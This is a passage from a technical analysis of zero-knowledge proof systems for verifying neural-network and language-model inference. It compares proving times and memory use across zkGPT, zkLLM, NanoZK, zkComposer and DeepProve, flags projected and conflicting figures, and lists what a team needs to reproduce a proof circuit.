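The two zkComposer rows show how a provider can trade time for memory. Proving the parts one after another takes more than nine times as long but needs less than a sixth of the memory, so each part could fit on a large graphics card. Longer prompts need much more memory. For example, zkGPT needed 532.4 GB for 256 tokens. Image networks are far less demanding. For VGG16, a standard image network, zkComposer took 20.6 seconds to produce a proof and used 17.1 GB of memory, while zkCNN took 67.0 seconds and used 9.6 GB.

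The systems do not all offer the same level of security. Qu and colleagues estimate that BN254 provides around 100 bits, while Wang assumes 128 bits for each part of a NanoZK proof. A system may be faster partly because its security level is lower.

It is also unclear how much of an inference some of the systems prove. Gailly and colleagues call zkGPT a partial proof of concept for a single token and say that zkLLM covers only specific components, such as softmax, but zkLLM's designers present it as a proof of the entire inference. Gailly and several co-authors work for Lagrange Labs, which develops DeepProve, so they have an interest in the distinction. Anyone rerunning these systems would still need to check which operations each proof includes.

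### NanoZK beyond width 128

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article about published performance figures, states that NanoZK's end-to-end measurements stop at width 128. Wang's own tables confirm this. At width 256 he measured attention alone, at 184.3 seconds, because the circuit for the complete block needed more than 64 GB of memory. GPT-2 has a width of 768. The 68 seconds per block at that width, and the 14 minutes for all 12 blocks, are projections.

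Wang assumes in his projection that a graphics card speeds up the elliptic-curve arithmetic by a factor of 15 to 30. In his tests on problems with 2^14 to 2^19 terms, the graphics card was 1.8 to 8.1 times as fast as a single processor thread, and never more than twice as fast as 32 threads. GPT-2 would involve larger problems, on which graphics cards usually do better, so the assumption may still be right.

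The projected 25 seconds for attention is also hard to derive from the measurements. Wang expects the time to grow with the square of the width, which would turn 184.3 seconds at width 256 into 1,659 seconds at 768. Dividing by 30 leaves 55 seconds. (The measured time only doubled between widths 128 and 256, so the growth may be slower than he expects.)

Some of the measurements also conflict. An appendix to *NanoZK* reports a total proving time of 0.479 seconds for a block of width 512. Another table, for the same type of processor, reports 50.2 seconds for a block of width 128 and says that attention alone ran out of memory at width 512. Until someone reruns the code, only the results for narrow blocks in the main tables are usable evidence of NanoZK's speed.

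### Speed-ups and overhead ratios

Qu and colleagues claim a speed-up of 279 times over a system by Hao and colleagues. That system's code was not public, so Qu's team added up times from its paper instead of running it on their own machine. Their other headline claim, a speed-up of 185 times over ZKML, is better supported because they ran both programs.

The zkGPT paper argues that zkGPT would probably beat zkLLM on equal hardware, since zkLLM ran on an A100, which has 30 times the computing power of the processor used for zkGPT. But that ratio compares floating-point speed, and a prover mostly does exact arithmetic on very large whole numbers.

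Gailly and colleagues claim a 20- to 60-fold speed advantage for DeepProve over the state of the art, but the size of the advantage depends on how one counts tokens. zkGPT takes 21.8 seconds per proof, or 2.75 proofs a minute. If each proof counts as one token, DeepProve's 174 tokens a minute is 63 times as fast. If each proof counts as the 32 tokens that GPT-2 processed, zkGPT handles 88 tokens a minute and DeepProve is only twice as fast. Counting one token per proof suits a service that needs a new proof for every generated word. Counting 32 would be fair if a single pass over the finished answer could prove all its words, which the zkGPT experiments do not test.

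Ratios of proving time to inference time vary just as much. For a small network of fully connected layers, noze calculates a ratio of 75 from two timings in *The Cost of Intelligence* by Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2026). In Sanjaya and colleagues' test, the ratio was about 1,560 for zkGPT and about 324 for zkComposer. Song's estimate for FlashProve was 71 to 93 per graphics card. These ratios can't be used to rank the systems, because they also depend on how efficiently the server runs the model without a proof. If a provider speeds up its ordinary inference, the ratio rises even if the proving time stays the same.

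### What another team needs to repeat a result

A model's name is not enough to reproduce its circuit. Another team needs at least the following:

- The model file, which contains the weights and the list of operations. If the weights are private, changing them changes the commitment but not necessarily the circuit. A different export of the same network may merge or split operations, and the compiler then chooses different gadgets.
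- The quantisation settings. At a scale of 32 instead of 16, the example neuron's constraint *v* = 16*q* + *r* would become *v* = 32*q* + *r*, and the range of valid remainders would double.
- The calibration data, the sample inputs that set the limits on intermediate values. Different samples can lead to wider limits and larger tables.
- The exact version of the compiler and its options, since these determine how it combines and arranges the constraints.
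- The setup parameters, including the number of rows in the circuit's table and any public curve points that the commitments use.
- The *verification key*, the public key for checking proofs.

Compiler options can change the model's output as well as the speed. zkGPT's "constraint fusion" merges two rounding steps into one. Suppose a network divides 23 by 4 twice, rounding to the nearest whole number each time. It rounds 5.75 to 6, then 1.5 to 2. With the steps merged, it divides 23 by 16 and rounds the result, about 1.44, to 1. Qu and colleagues prove that merging never increases the rounding error, but a proof of the output 2 would fail in the merged circuit. Without this option, zkGPT took 33.2 seconds instead of 21.8. With both of its main optimisations turned off, it took 52.3 seconds.

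Quantisation also affects whether the proved model is accurate enough to use. Qu and colleagues tested their 16-bit version of GPT-2 on three collections of text. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only slightly, for example from 29.3 to 29.5 on WikiText-2. A team that uses fewer bits to get a faster proof has to repeat this test.

Wang's measurements show why the setup parameters matter. He reports two results for attention at width 128. With a table of 2^21 rows, proving took 92.9 seconds and verification took 1.75 seconds. With 2^17 rows, proving took 46.8 seconds and verification took 24 milliseconds. He warns against comparing the two sets because they come from different machines, but the row counts show that the circuits were different too.

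In a system such as Halo2, software calculates the verification key from the circuit and the setup parameters, so two teams can compare keys before they compare times. If the keys match, the circuits are the same. If they don't, at least one item on the list differs, but the teams can't tell which from the key alone. Comparing proofs doesn't help, because a zero-knowledge prover adds fresh random numbers each time, so two honest proofs of the same answer contain different bytes.

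### Public code and independent tests

The source code for zkGPT has been public since January 2025, contrary to Wang's statement that neither zkGPT nor zkLLM has a public implementation. *ZK-GPT* (2025), a record on the research archive Zenodo, provides the code with a checksum that lets other teams confirm they have the same file. The download is only 668.5 KB, so GPT-2's roughly 124 million weights, which would take up at least 124 MB at one byte each, have to come from somewhere else. Qu and colleagues ran zkLLM on their own A100 server, so they evidently had the code for zkLLM.

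Wang's comparison table also lists zkLLM's lookup tables as 8-bit, although the published zkLLM experiments used 16-bit tables (65,536 entries). It is safer to take such figures from the original papers. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that OpenLLM outperforms earlier end-to-end systems but give no numbers there.

Some conferences ask researchers to submit their code and data for others to examine. The International Association for Cryptologic Research's artefact archive has an entry for *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for verifiable deep learning. An archived program lets others repeat the tests, but somebody still has to run it on known hardware and publish the times.

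No team without a competing system appears to have measured the main language-model provers side by side. Sanjaya and colleagues came closest, running zkGPT and zkComposer on the same machine with the same number of threads. Their version of zkGPT ran fastest with 64 threads, at 141.1 seconds, so using each system's best setting would reduce zkComposer's speed advantage only from 4.83 to 4.6 times.

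### Who uses these proofs?

At 30.6 seconds per proof, Sanjaya and colleagues' machine could prove about 2,800 responses a day, compared with the more than 900,000 it could produce without proofs. Proving every answer is therefore impractical for an ordinary chat service, even with GPT-2, which has less than a thousandth of the weights of Llama-3.1-405B. Occasional audits are more realistic, since the 299 complete proofs in the earlier sampling example would take about two and a half hours.

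The known commercial uses are still small and mostly in finance, like the Qiro and RockyBot projects mentioned at the start. noze discusses a more recent product, Attestable, which launched with performance claims for proofs of inference. As of 12 August 2026, outsiders had no public code for repeating its benchmarks, and they could not review the soundness of its proof system because the company had not said which one it used.

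In *Beyond Training*, a September review, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of twenty methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI services, using evidence from four large vendors. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. Ansari counts a method as deployable if a major provider uses the underlying technology in production, even if the complete safeguard does not exist yet. He also finds that the methods are only this ready if the company running the model cooperates. Customers usually ask for a zero-knowledge proof because that company might not cooperate.

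Buyers who need evidence today can ask for hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. noze notes that NVIDIA's H100 cards already offer this, but the vendor's guarantee does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.
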